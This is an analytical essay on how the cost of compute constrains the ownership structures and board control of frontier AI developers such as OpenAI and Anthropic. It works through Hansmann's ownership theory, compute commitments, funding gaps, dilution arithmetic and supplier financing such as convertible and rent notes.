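# How Compute Costs Limit the Ownership and Governance of Frontier AI Developers

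## What it means to own and to control an AI developer

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training and running these models requires compute, meaning chips, data centres and power. A developer can spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute, much of it under contracts it signed years earlier. Its funding gap is the amount by which its spending exceeds its earnings in a given period. Investors, lenders, chip makers, cloud companies or a parent company have to fill that gap, and they usually want something in return.

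The terms on which AI developers raise money for compute matter even to people who will never own shares in them. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both rejected the ordinary company form out of concern for safety. The concern was that a developer focused only on profit would make unsafe choices when those choices brought in more money. Each company gave power over its board to people whom investors do not choose. This arrangement will not last if developers can get money for compute only on terms that undo it. Whether that happens depends on what owners can demand, and the everyday idea of an owner combines two different things.

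### Two rights

The standard account of ownership comes from *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), by the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann. His later chapter, *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), defines owners as people who hold both control rights and earnings rights. Control rights are the power to decide, above all to elect and remove directors. Earnings rights are the claim to what is left after the firm has paid all its costs and debts. Most firms give both rights to the same people, because people who run a firm but get none of its profits have little incentive to make any.

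Ownership and control don't have to go together, though. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a single share of a special class. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, that share carries no right to earnings, but the trust uses it to elect a majority of the board. Amazon, which holds about 14.6% of Anthropic's stock according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), elects no directors.

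Neither of them is an owner under Hansmann's definition. He defines ownership by formal rights, so he counts the scattered shareholders of a large listed company as its owners even if they hardly ever vote. A nonprofit has no owners, because nobody may both control it and take its surplus. For AI developers, it is usually clearer to ask who holds each right than to argue over who counts as an owner.

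Why, then, do investors own most large firms, when customers or employees could? Hansmann starts from a firm's "patrons", meaning everyone who deals with it as a supplier or a customer, suppliers of capital included. A patron who deals with the firm at arm's length runs the risk that the firm will exploit him. Making him an owner removes the firm's reason to do it. But ownership has its own costs: someone has to bear the risk and watch the managers, and a large group of owners has to reach decisions. Write O(j) for the cost of ownership if group j owns the firm, and C(i, j) for the cost of dealing by contract with group i in that case. The efficient owner is the group j that makes this sum smallest:

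O(j) + C(1, j) + C(2, j) + … + C(n, j)

Consider an example with invented numbers, in which a group's cost of contracting with itself is zero. If investors own a firm, ownership costs 3 and contracts with customers cost 4, for a total of 7. If customers own it, ownership costs 5 and contracts with investors cost 1, for a total of 6, so customers should own the firm. Now suppose the firm needs far more capital, which raises the cost of contracts with investors who are not owners to 10. Customer ownership then costs 15 in total and investor ownership still costs 7, so investors should own the firm, even though nothing about the customers has changed.

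Capital is expensive to get from people who are not owners because one side can exploit the other whether loans are short or long. With short loans, lenders can threaten not to renew. This is hold-up, which means using a partner's dependence, once it has committed itself, to win better terms. With long loans, the firm can gamble with the lenders' money, or pay it out as dividends, and leave them with the loss. Hansmann explains that the ordinary company removes the firm's reason to cheat its suppliers of capital by making them, or a large part of them, owners.

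The sum in Hansmann's theory counts only costs to patrons, so it leaves out people who are harmed by a model but never bought anything from its developer. This omission matters a good deal for AI. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as one giant problem of this sort, a cost that falls on outsiders. Hansmann's theory may therefore explain which forms of ownership tend to win out, but it gives no reason to think that those forms are the safe ones.

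### Shares, loans and what lies between

Equity investors buy shares in a company. The company doesn't promise to repay them, but they get a right to its earnings and usually a vote. Debt is money that the company must repay with interest whether or not it does well. Lenders have no vote, though the loan contract may restrict what the company does. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, also offers to finance the rent on it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes interest that is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At 9%, compounded once a year, such a debt grows by more than half in five years.

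A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on stated terms, so the holder can start as a lender and later share in the company's gains. Part of Amazon's stake in Anthropic began as convertible notes, which became shares when the company went public in November 2026. Until such notes convert, a rise in the value of the company's shares can appear in its accounts as a loss, because it increases what the company owes the noteholders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a paper loss of about $80 billion at Anthropic to this effect.

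Non-voting shares carry rights to earnings but no vote, except where the law requires one. When Anthropic went public, it also sold about $26.0 billion of these shares privately to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026). Companies now separate votes from earnings fairly often. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

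### The structures

Two questions tell most of the story about any structure: who elects the board, and who may receive the profits.

Shareholders own and control an investor-owned company, normally in proportion to the capital they put in. Hansmann calls this form a "capital cooperative" because the suppliers of one input, capital, own the firm.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is owned and controlled in the same way as an ordinary corporation, but its directors have a different duty. Delaware law, as quoted in Frazier's *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (2025), requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and with the interests of those whom the company materially affects. McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that this duty has much effect by itself, because shareholders still choose the directors.

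Nonprofit control gives a charity the power to appoint a for-profit company's board. The charity may not distribute profits to owners, and its directors typically choose their own successors. The form is attractive because the company can still sell shares and pay its investors.

The members of a cooperative elect its board and share its surplus. They may be workers, customers or suppliers. Many farm cooperatives allocate votes and earnings by the value of the crops each member delivers. Cooperatives can be large and technical businesses. Hansmann describes how Bank of America, which once owned the VISA card system and licensed it to other banks, eventually sold it to them after they grew wary of depending on a licensor that could exploit them.

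The government appoints the board of a state-owned developer, and the public treasury receives the profits. The term "state-backed" is looser and covers developers that receive money, guarantees or purchase orders from the government, perhaps in exchange for a stake or a board seat, while existing shareholders otherwise keep their rights.

Finally, an AI developer can be a unit of a larger company. The parent either picks the unit's directors or runs it without a separate board, and it takes the profits, which ultimately belong to the parent's shareholders. If the unit is legally a separate company, the parent can control it completely without giving the unit's creditors a claim on the parent's other assets.

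### Who holds what in December 2026

Real developers mix these forms. OpenAI Group is a PBC controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation can also remove them, but it is not the only body that can, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by critics of OpenAI's restructuring.

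The Foundation also has earnings rights. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* puts its stake at about 26% in October 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* puts Microsoft's, the largest outside holding at the time, at 27%. Both shares have probably shrunk since, because OpenAI raised more money in 2026. The Japanese investor SoftBank alone put in another $30 billion that year, bringing its total to $64.6 billion, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

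At Anthropic the trust elects four of seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold one further special share, with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no earnings rights, and that vote fills the other three seats. Members of the public who buy ordinary shares get earnings rights and a vote that counts for very little: Lichtenberg quotes the company's own warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". (Anyone who reads the legal documents side by side should know that "Class N" is the name of the controlling share at OpenAI and of the non-voting share at Anthropic.)

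| Developer | Structure | Who elects the board | Who holds the earnings rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under nonprofit control | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation (about 26%) and Microsoft (about 27%), both as of October 2025; SoftBank (about 13%, November 2026); employees and other investors |
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust; listed on the stock market | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four seats; in effect the co-founders for three | Amazon (about 14.6%) and Google (about 13.4%), both without votes; co-founders, employees, other investors and the public |
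| Google DeepMind | Unit of a larger company | Google's parent, Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with extra votes | Alphabet's shareholders |
| xAI | Unit of a larger company | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | SpaceX's shareholders |
| Meta | Investor-owned company | Shareholders, with most votes in Mark Zuckerberg's hands | Meta's shareholders |

The table includes no cooperatives or state-owned companies. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are also for-profit companies, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. xAI quietly gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024. It now belongs to a company that raised $75 billion in its June 2026 IPO, a sum that CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) compares with the amount Anthropic raised.

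The right to elect a board is the best single measure of control, but an incomplete one. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Contracts may also give suppliers control that they lack as shareholders. Zinner lists terms that govern when Anthropic can draw on promised money, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that the existence of these terms does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

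### The funding argument

Many people who worry about the governance of AI developers suspect that compute costs weaken oversight by forcing these companies into structures that suit investors and suppliers.

1. Staying at the frontier takes more money than a developer can earn, or collect in gifts, in time.
2. Those who supply money or compute ask for returns or control.
3. Some structures cannot grant these and remain what they are.
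4. Developers with such structures therefore fall behind or change form.
5. The change weakens oversight.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein stated most of this in 2024. They wrote that nonprofits cannot take equity investors, which puts them at a big disadvantage in raising capital. To compete, nonprofits will probably have to become more like their for-profit rivals, "thus undermining the case for their special corporate structure". Frazier recounts that OpenAI's leaders had already concluded in 2019 that donations could not pay for frontier models, and so set up a for-profit subsidiary that offered investors capped returns.

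The phrase "in time" matters because a developer might eventually earn enough to pay what it owes, but only after the payment is due. Whether it can borrow the money in the meantime depends on how lenders judge its future revenue.

"Returns or control" covers two different demands. A supplier that buys non-voting shares asks for returns but not for a say in choosing the board. If every supplier accepted those terms, a charity or a trust could keep choosing the directors. A defender of the argument would then have to show that the need to produce returns weakens oversight even when suppliers have no votes.

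The claim that some structures cannot grant what investors want applies most strongly to charities and cooperatives. A pure charity has no shares to sell, and a cooperative that gives its members' votes to outside investors is no longer a cooperative. A PBC can sell voting shares and remain a PBC, so the claim applies to it only if it has a further safeguard, such as Anthropic's trust. A unit of a larger company gets its money from the parent, so its case depends on what the parent asks for.

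The fourth premise assumes that nobody will pay the bill and ask for little in return. A government might, or a very rich donor.

Whether oversight is weaker depends on the comparison. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee whom Frazier quotes, judged that OpenAI's 2025 plans fell short of its legal obligation as a charity to put the public's interest over profits. But a PBC under a charity's control has an extra safeguard compared with an ordinary investor-owned company. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that even if a developer keeps all its safeguards, its caution does little to protect the public from what faster-moving rivals build.

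## How large the compute bill is and when it falls due

The funding argument begins with the claim that staying at the frontier takes more money than a developer can earn or raise in donations in time. Whether that is true depends on how much compute costs, when payment is due, and how much revenue the developer has received by then.

### What the money buys

Press reports on the cost of an AI model usually mean its final training run, the one that produces the model people get to use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, priced such runs for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. They divided the number of arithmetic operations in a run by the number one chip gets through in an hour, then multiplied by the hourly rent of a chip:

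cost = operations in the run ÷ (chip's top speed per second × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × rent per chip-hour

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips have a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, achieve a quarter of it and rent for $2 an hour each, a run of that size would cost about $9 million.

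A charity could pay that, but the formula leaves out most of the work. Before the final run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23% and 12% of this spending. The estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but the share was well under half at each.

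Developers also need compute to answer users' questions. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of Anthropic's projections, that the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data, puts compute at $6.8 billion of that. About $4.1 billion of the compute spending went to training and research, which leaves about $2.7 billion for serving users.

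Figures for compute spending go out of date within months. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

### Paying before the customers arrive

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion before it opens, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic rents most of its capacity from companies that own data centres, and an owner that has spent that much wants to be sure of the rent. A minimum-spend contract gives that assurance because the buyer owes a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity.

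Anthropic has signed such contracts with three cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the minimums in the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 as $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, or $276.2 billion in total. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms. The Microsoft contract runs to May 2033, the Google contract to July 2033 and the Amazon contract to April 2036. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if it had spent only $80 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it could owe another $30 billion for capacity it never used. Anthropic can end any of the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

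Anthropic has some protection if a supplier is late. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as the supplier delivers capacity, and Zinner adds that Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft never delivers. Neither protection helps if the capacity arrives on time but Anthropic has too few customers for it.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) recounts how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained at a conference in December 2025 why developers commit to compute in advance. A developer has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. It may be unable to pay if it arranges too much, but it loses customers to competitors if it arranges too little. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning one it expects to beat about nine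 times in ten.

Being cautious about signing long-term compute contracts can also be expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at rates well above those in its long-term ones. The company named this as a main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

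A compute bill fixed in advance takes a smaller share of revenue as revenue grows. Anthropic's compute cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Zinner reports that the company attributes the lower share to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. But if Anthropic had earned half as much in the first half of 2026 and owed the same bill, compute would have cost 110% of its revenue.

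Anthropic's compute costs have already risen once as a share of its revenue. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion of compute against $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter, or 48%. In the third quarter, compute was nearly $10 billion and revenue was $17.0 billion, which raised the share to a little under 60%.

Anthropic's customers have made few spending commitments of their own. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future business.

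### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank in the first public version of its prospectus, released on 26 October. Reporters and analysts had been adding up their own totals for weeks, but did not all count the same things. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) reported a September count by the news site The Information. In October, Parekh's *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill* broke down a larger total from a draft of the prospectus.

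| Total | Where it appeared | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean, 2 November | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| $517 billion | Parekh, September | Compute deals known before the prospectus |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of contracts with various providers, plus $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031; leaves out $125.2 billion of rent for Anthropic's own data-centre programme |
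| Up to $750 billion | Kahn and Parekh, October | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases; the draft's total included up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, 28 October | A round estimate made while the official total was still blank |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo, 3 November | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
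| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, 14 November | Anthropic's own total, updated on 10 November |

The last two best show what Anthropic has signed, but they don't reliably show what it must pay whatever happens. Some totals combine different kinds of sums. Kahn, for example, counts $389.9 billion pledged to four suppliers, which equals October's minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft plus a $120.5 billion upper limit for SpaceXAI, whose agreements either side can cancel from early 2027. Zinner warns against adding such figures together, because a minimum, a cancellable contract and an estimate that depends on future deliveries do not bind the company to the same degree.

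The timing of Anthropic's compute bill matters more than its total, because annual costs under the contracts signed so far are highest before the end of 2030. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in total before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Spread evenly within each period, that is about $71 billion in the first year, $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030, and $30 billion a year afterwards. The post-2030 figure will certainly rise as Anthropic signs more contracts.

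Parekh puts OpenAI's total at $750 billion. This is hard to check against its suppliers' accounts, which seldom list a customer's contract separately. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Google's accounts, for example, include its Anthropic deal only as part of a backlog of cloud orders worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's yearly spending is easier to compare. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That is more than Anthropic's pace of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter, so a smaller published total doesn't necessarily mean a smaller bill today.

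### The funding gap

To put the funding gap G into a formula, write C for compute, X for all other spending and R for revenue:

G = C + X − R

For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates that C was $6.8 billion, X was $2.9 billion and R was $4.5 billion. That leaves a gap of $5.2 billion, which is more than the company's revenue. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at about $34 billion, a gap of $20.9 billion, and reports that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft.

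Now take Anthropic in the twelve months from October 2026. C is at least the $70.7 billion already committed. X takes some guesswork. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter came to $17.5 billion. Without compute, and without a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations that involved no cash, about $5.5 billion is left, or $22 billion over a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, R would be $67.8 billion:

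G = 70.7 + 22 − 67.8 ≈ $25 billion

If its revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would need about $25 billion from its savings or from outside sources. By a rough calculation, revenue growth of about 13% a quarter would close that gap if other costs did not change, and revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. Anthropic will probably need faster growth than 13%, because it is likely to hire more people and rent more compute than it has yet contracted for. Still, its position is much stronger than in 2025, when no plausible growth within the year could have covered its costs.

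### What each share sale takes from existing holders

A developer that fills the gap by selling new shares dilutes its existing shareholders, meaning that they own a smaller fraction of the company. If the company raises an amount M and is worth V afterwards, the new investors own M/V of it, and each earlier holder's fraction is multiplied by 1 − M/V.

Imagine a charity that owns all of a developer and lets it sell 20% of itself to new investors in each of six rounds. The charity ends up with 0.8⁶, or about 26%. It still has 51% after the third round and loses its majority in the fourth. (The rounds are invented to show the arithmetic. They are not OpenAI's history, although the result happens to be close to the stake its Foundation held in October 2025.)

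How much a funding gap of a given size dilutes existing shareholders depends on what investors think the company is worth. A company worth $125 billion after the sale has to sell 20% of itself to raise $25 billion. Parekh puts Anthropic's value in October 2026 at around $2 trillion, and at that price raising $25 billion would take only 1.25%. Dilution is therefore worst when a developer's bills are large compared with what investors expect of it. This is likely to be a serious problem for a developer trying to reach the frontier for the first time, while one that is already there and growing fast can raise very large sums with little dilution.

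The charity may keep control even after its stake is diluted, because the new shares may carry no votes and its power over the board may not depend on how many shares it holds.

### Can revenue pay the bill?

An obvious reply to the first premise is that frontier developers may soon cover their own costs. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) calculate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Mowshowitz goes further and calls Anthropic profitable, citing its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. He also observes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it in October, before it went public.

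The company's $131 billion in cash would cover the compute due in the next twelve months almost twice over. But it is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks, because the money came from selling stakes to investors, not from earnings or gifts. It shows that investors were willing to pay, which was not in dispute.

Anthropic can meet its commitments without selling more shares if its revenue keeps growing at close to its recent pace. But growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company's warning that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations. Even a profitable developer has reason to keep raising money, because it would be unwise to run down its reserves when its bills are fixed and its customers can leave.

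Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders put up nearly $50 billion for the programme, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, and suppliers guaranteed a large part of the debt. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near term. I think that is right, and it is compatible with the premise that compute costs limit how frontier developers are owned and governed.

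Anthropic had to use other people's money and promise to repay it long before its own earnings could have covered the repayment.

The premise therefore holds for the period when today's frontier developers were reaching the frontier, but it is much less certain for the years ahead, at least for Anthropic. Later profits do not undo the earlier deals, because investors who bought shares when the gap was wide keep them after it closes.

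### Following a few months behind

Another reply is that no developer has to pay the frontier price. Researchers keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and a developer that waits can copy what the leaders have learned. DeepSeek-R1 used about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI tentatively estimates for o1, the OpenAI model it followed.

Efficiency gains have made it cheaper to match last year's models, but they have not made it cheaper to develop frontier models. Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled each year while these savings were accumulating, because leading developers also benefit from them and spend what they save on stronger models. The savings therefore do not undercut the first premise, which is about the cost of this year's models.

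The best evidence on the cost of staying slightly behind the frontier concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, a gap in ability similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the year that Denain and Wu examined for each company, two developers of open-weight models, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute, against OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. These figures don't quite give the cost of a four-month lag, because they cover two particular companies in an earlier period, while the lag is measured from whichever open-weight model is best at the time. But they suggest that staying some way behind the leaders takes hundreds of millions of dollars a year in research compute, compared with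 billions to be among them.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. It might invent better methods, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and can pay researchers more. It might copy the leaders' methods, but it would have to work out what they did and then run its own training, which could take three months while the leaders move on. The most promising route is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

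A follower of this kind depends on a leading developer to pay for a stronger model first and then let outsiders use it. If the leading developers kept their best models to themselves, distillation would become much harder and the lag would probably grow.

Whether being four months behind still counts as being at the frontier depends on a developer's aim. A charity that wants to offer the public a capable, inexpensive model loses little by waiting. But if it wants to find the dangers of the most capable systems before anyone releases them, a four-month delay usually means those systems are already in use. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to compete at the frontier, and the cheaper option of staying months behind would not meet that aim.

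Developers that follow the frontier sometimes take on outside owners too. MiniMax and Z.ai spend far less than the leading developers, but both sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

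## Paying for compute with shares, credits and notes

Chip makers and cloud companies want to sell developers more compute than the developers can pay for out of revenue, so they often help fill the funding gap. In a compute-for-equity deal, a supplier gets a stake in the developer in exchange for chips, cloud capacity or money tied to buying them. Suppliers also lend to developers or promise to cover part of other lenders' losses. One assumption of the funding argument is that whoever provides money or compute asks for returns or control in exchange. How much a supplier asks for depends a good deal on what it would lose if the developer failed, which varies by arrangement.

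### Cloud credits

A cloud credit is a prepaid right to use computing services from one provider only. Microsoft used credits in its early funding of OpenAI. It announced a $1 billion investment in 2019 and a much larger one in January 2023, which the press put at $10 billion. In November 2023, the press reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that a significant part of the investment would come as computing on Microsoft's cloud instead of cash, but did not give the exact split.

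Credits usually cost the provider less than their face value. Suppose a cloud company gives a developer $1 billion of credits for $1 billion of shares, and providing the computing costs the company $600 million in power, staff and wear on its chips (the numbers are invented). The company then gets a $1 billion stake for $600 million. If the developer fails after using half the credits, the cloud company loses about $300 million, provided it can rent the remaining capacity to somebody else.

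Credits let the developer get computing without cash, but it can't spend them on salaries or at a cheaper provider. It may also stay with the provider after the credits run out, because moving its software and data to another cloud takes work. Payments to Microsoft still made up close to half of OpenAI's total costs in 2025.

### Share purchases in instalments

Amazon and Google have given Anthropic cash for shares and promised more if certain conditions are met, under agreements described by Zinner. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of non-voting shares in April 2026 and offered up to $15 billion more. Anthropic can ask for $5 billion of this each time the compute capacity under its contracts with Amazon reaches an agreed milestone. Amazon then pays in exchange for shares, or for an interest-free note if an ownership cap prevents it from taking more shares. Anthropic can use the money to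 pay its bills, including those from Amazon.

Paying in steps limits what Amazon can lose. If Anthropic failed after the first milestone, Amazon would lose the money it had already paid for shares, because shareholders are repaid only after creditors, but it would keep the other $10 billion. By then, Amazon would also have supplied a good deal of capacity and been paid for at least some of it.

Google's agreement, signed in March, follows the same pattern with different conditions. Google bought about $10.0 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more until December 2030. The second sum depends on conditions in some of Anthropic's compute contracts with other companies and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the part that depends on revenue. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets, but outsiders can't tell by how much because, as Rijo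 notes, the company blacked out the targets in the published contract.

The revenue condition could let Google postpone funding when Anthropic needs more of it. If Anthropic's revenue drops by $5 billion, its funding gap grows by the same amount, while the minimum payments it owes its cloud suppliers stay the same. Conditional finance of this kind is therefore worth less as insurance than its headline amount.

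Anthropic removed some of this uncertainty when it went public in November. Google bought another $10 billion of shares at the public price, which counted towards its $20 billion and left $10 billion still on offer. The chip maker AMD had agreed in July to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it paid half at once. Zinner calculates that the two purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional money into cash.

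### How a rising share price produces a loss

For its older investment in Anthropic, Amazon instead holds interest-free convertible notes with a principal of $6.2 billion. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the notes convert into a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion, or roughly $3.37 a share.

If Anthropic had failed early, Amazon, as a lender, would have been ahead of the shareholders for repayment. Amazon also has a right of set-off, so it can recover some of the loan at maturity by withholding money it owes Anthropic under their other contracts. Because Anthropic did well instead, the shares promised under the notes were worth about $152.8 billion at the IPO price of $83, nearly 25 times the loan.

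Anthropic records the notes as a debt at their current value, which is far above the $6.2 billion it borrowed. When the share price P is well above $3.37, a holder will want the shares and not the repayment, so the value of the notes is close to

value of notes = number of shares × P

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion, or about $70.91 for each of the 1.84 billion shares. If the share price rises by $10, the debt grows by about $18.4 billion, and Anthropic has to report the increase as a loss. It records no matching gain, because a company doesn't count the value of its own shares as an asset.

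*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the filings, put these charges at $94.3 billion for the first nine months of the year. Such charges can greatly distort reported results. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, but its net loss was $23.3 billion, most of it from the notes, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

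The charge records a cost to the other shareholders, even though no cash left the company. Anthropic owes Amazon shares worth many times what Amazon lent, and issuing them will leave everyone else with a smaller fraction of the company. The seven suppliers and chip companies that bought shares alongside the IPO paid $26.0 billion for 313 million shares, or about 2.4% of the company, while Amazon's $6.2 billion secured almost six times as many shares. This is the clearest example so far of how expensive it is to raise money for compute before the revenue arrives.

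Because of Amazon's ownership cap, notes for only about 293 million shares converted at the IPO, and notes for some 1.55 billion shares remain. A $1 rise in Anthropic's share price therefore still adds about $1.5 billion to its reported losses, and a $1 fall adds about as much to its reported profits.

### Broadcom's rent notes

Broadcom, which designs chips for Google and other customers, has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion without handing over any cash. Anthropic can use the loan only for the quarterly rent a subsidiary owes Broadcom for equipment. When rent is due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note for part of it instead of paying. Rijo, who read the contract, found that the notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter.

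With an annual rate r, a note for an amount P grows after t years to

debt = P × (1 + r/4)^(4t)

A $1 billion note at 9% grows by 2.25% each quarter, so after five years Anthropic owes about $1.56 billion ($1 billion × 1.0225²⁰). At 13%, the quarterly rate is 3.25% and the debt reaches about $1.90 billion. Postponing $1 billion of rent for five years therefore costs about $340 million more if Anthropic issues the note during a breach period.

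The whole facility would not grow quite so fast, since Anthropic would draw it gradually. KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, so the notes could cover about a third of it. Suppose Anthropic issued $2.1 billion of notes at the end of every quarter for five years, all at 9%. By the last one it would owe about $52 billion on $42 billion of postponed rent. (This schedule is invented, and Anthropic may never use the full amount.)

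If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would be left with unpaid notes and a good deal of unpaid rent on equipment it had already supplied. Broadcom has taken some precautions. In April 2026, Anthropic paid cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and it may have to add more. As the lessor, Broadcom could also reclaim the equipment, though the equipment might be worth much less if demand for AI chips slumped around the same time. Broadcom can bring in another financier to provide the money, and the notes can convert into Anthropic shares.

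Like Google's revenue condition, the default terms could deprive Anthropic of financing when it most needs it. According to KSL, Anthropic has warned that certain defaults could make a large part of its lease payments due at once and limit its right to use the $42 billion to pay them.

### Guaranteeing other people's loans

A supplier can also help a developer borrow from somebody else. Epoch AI describes how $34.5 billion of debt financed chips for Anthropic. A separate company, created for the deal, borrows from investors, buys racks of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses Anthropic's rent to repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

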